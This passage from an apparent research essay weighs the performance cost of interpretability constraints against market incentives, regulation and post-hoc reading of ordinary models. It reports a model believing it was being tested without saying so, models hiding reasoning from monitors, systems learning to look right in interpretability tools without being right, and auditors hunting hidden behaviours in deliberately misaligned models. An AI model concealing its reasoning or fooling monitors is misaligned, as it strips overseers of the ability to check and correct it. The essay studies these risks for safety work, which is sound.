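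- Being late doesn't slow a developer's later progress. If companies use their best models to develop the next ones, a developer with a weaker model may fall further behind.

Faster growth also makes the delay look less serious than it is, because it shortens the delay in months while the constrained developer stays behind by the same factor $M$ in effective compute.

### Can developers split a general system by task?

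To apply transparency constraints only to tasks where they reduce performance little, a company must be able to separate those tasks from the ones where the loss is large. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which this separation would be fairly natural. He argues that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new services. Developers could then choose a different constraint for each one. Hubinger's post on Olah mentions Drexler as a notable exception to the view that agents are the shortest path to advanced AI.

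Gwern's essay makes the opposing case that an agent should improve faster than a tool that waits for instructions, because it can learn which information to gather, which experiments to run and how to use its compute. One might add that passing work between separate services loses information that a single system, trained as a whole, could keep. Even if Gwern is right, his argument favours agents over tools, not opaque systems over transparent ones. An agent could have a readable network, and a service with a narrow task could have an unreadable one. His reasoning supports the competitiveness argument only to the extent that transparency depends on splitting the system up.

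The experiments give some support to both sides. Han and colleagues found that large language models already keep broad domains largely separate, but a developer who trains a separate model for each task loses the gains from joint training that Standley and colleagues measured. The boundaries between domains also differ from the boundaries between what is hard and what is easy to represent under a constraint. Answering a question about contract law, for example, can require both the name of an obscure case, which is hard to represent under some constraints, and a simple comparison of dates, which is not.

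Splitting by request is easier. A company can send invoices to a readable model and programming questions to an ordinary one. It has to judge the difficulty of each request before either model starts work, and a mistake gives the customer either a worse answer or a less transparent one.

Agents are harder to split because one assignment contains many kinds of work. Suppose an agent arranges a business trip. A sparse decision tree could compare the fares, and a person could check it. But a planner has to decide whether the traveller should skip a meeting to catch a cheaper flight, and planning is the part least likely to fit a simple readable model. If the planner stays opaque, people can see what each step did without knowing why the agent chose it. Requiring the planner to pass its instructions in readable form would help, but Hu and colleagues showed with modular networks that readable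 intermediate steps don't always reflect how a system reaches its answer.

### Would buyers or regulators make up the difference?

Transparent systems can have an advantage when buyers value being able to read how a model works. A hospital that needs doctors to check every X-ray grade may prefer a model with named concepts to one that is two points more accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can taste the result and has little reason to pay to see the model's internal workings. There is little evidence of what buyers would pay. Guide Labs sells access to Steerling-8B, which shows that the company expects demand but not how large that demand is.

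Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. (The headline describes a delay to the model's release, while Amodei's announcement concerns pretraining.) But investors were reacting to a postponement, not a permanent loss of performance, and share prices move for many reasons.

Anthropic's own experience also suggests that market rewards have limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's strategy as succeeding commercially while building carefully, so that AI companies would compete on safety. He writes that he has since become convinced that this isn't enough and that developers must also improve their models more slowly.

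Regulation changes the argument differently, because if every developer has to accept a constraint, the whole industry slows down and nobody gains an advantage by skipping it. Amodei's second essay on the subject proposes principles for American legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. As described there, the principles concern testing, access and speed rather than a model's architecture. Developers would benefit from a readable design only indirectly, if auditors could approve such a model sooner or refused to approve one they couldn't understand.

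A national law would still leave foreign competitors free to skip the constraint. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks this probably requires international coordination. Such an agreement would allow forms of transparency with much larger multipliers. At a growth rate of $g = 12$, three years is enough to recover from a multiplier of about 1,700, which is more than Gao and colleagues' highest estimate. However, a slowdown would probably also reduce the growth of compute and the pace of new algorithms, so the same multiplier would take longer to recover. With $g = 4$, three years would cover a multiplier of only 64.

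### Reading ordinary models instead

Developers can avoid the performance cost altogether by training an ordinary model and studying it afterwards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats the ability to look inside a model as one of the things that determine whether people lose control of it. That ability doesn't have to come from a structural constraint.

Two leading laboratories have become less ambitious about fully understanding ordinary models. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into parts and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a similar change at Google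 DeepMind a year earlier. If unconstrained models were easy to understand fully, there would be no need to accept worse performance for the sake of transparency. The difficulty means that constraints could still be useful, but it doesn't show that they would work at the scale of these companies' models.

Partial reading already has practical uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One learns to turn the model's internal activity into a text description, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from that description alone. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the text must have preserved much of the information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model believed it was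 being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

One weakness is that the training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activity, but does not directly reward true descriptions. Madsen and colleagues' objection to explaining finished models therefore applies here too.

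Reading also takes compute. If a description is 100 tokens long, a copy of the model has to produce 100 tokens to explain the model's activity at a single token. Describing every token would therefore take about 100 times as much compute as running the model, the lower end of the estimate for weight sparsity. But developers can choose how much to read. They might describe one token in a thousand, or only the tokens just before the agent sends a payment. A weight-sparse model needs the extra compute for everything it does, including training.

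The case for looking inside models is getting stronger because reading what they write may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. This strengthens the case for transparency constraints only if tools for looking inside ordinary models can't provide the information that monitoring loses.

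Ordinary models may also be more readable than researchers thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model that shaped the field's views. Cammarata, who wrote the essay, blames weak tools and problems in the model's architecture. He reports that with later architectural improvements, but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Developers had made those improvements to help deep networks learn, so the transparency was a side effect of improving performance. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls his essay a working hypothesis. His claim that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters goes well beyond one image model.

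*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons in ordinary language models are useful for safety work. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had given a model. A neuron can be a useful detector even if it has several meanings, so these results don't show that a person could follow the model's whole computation.

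A constraint, like a tool for reading models, can also give a misleading picture of the model. *Interpretability Isn't Free* quotes Gwern's worry that methods for making models interpretable encourage a simple-looking surface while the real computation stays hidden. Leakage and residual channels are mild versions of this. Competition could make it worse, because some of the constraints that reduce performance least, and so appeal most to competing companies, also leave the most room for unnamed information. Olah and his co-authors similarly warned that a model trained using interpretability tools might learn to look right in the tool without being right.

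Whether a constraint is worth the lost performance therefore also depends on how much more it lets people find out about the model. In an automated test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the text descriptions beat the baselines. Researchers could train the same hidden behaviour into a constrained model and an ordinary one, give the auditors of each the best available tools and equal compute, and compare how often they find it.
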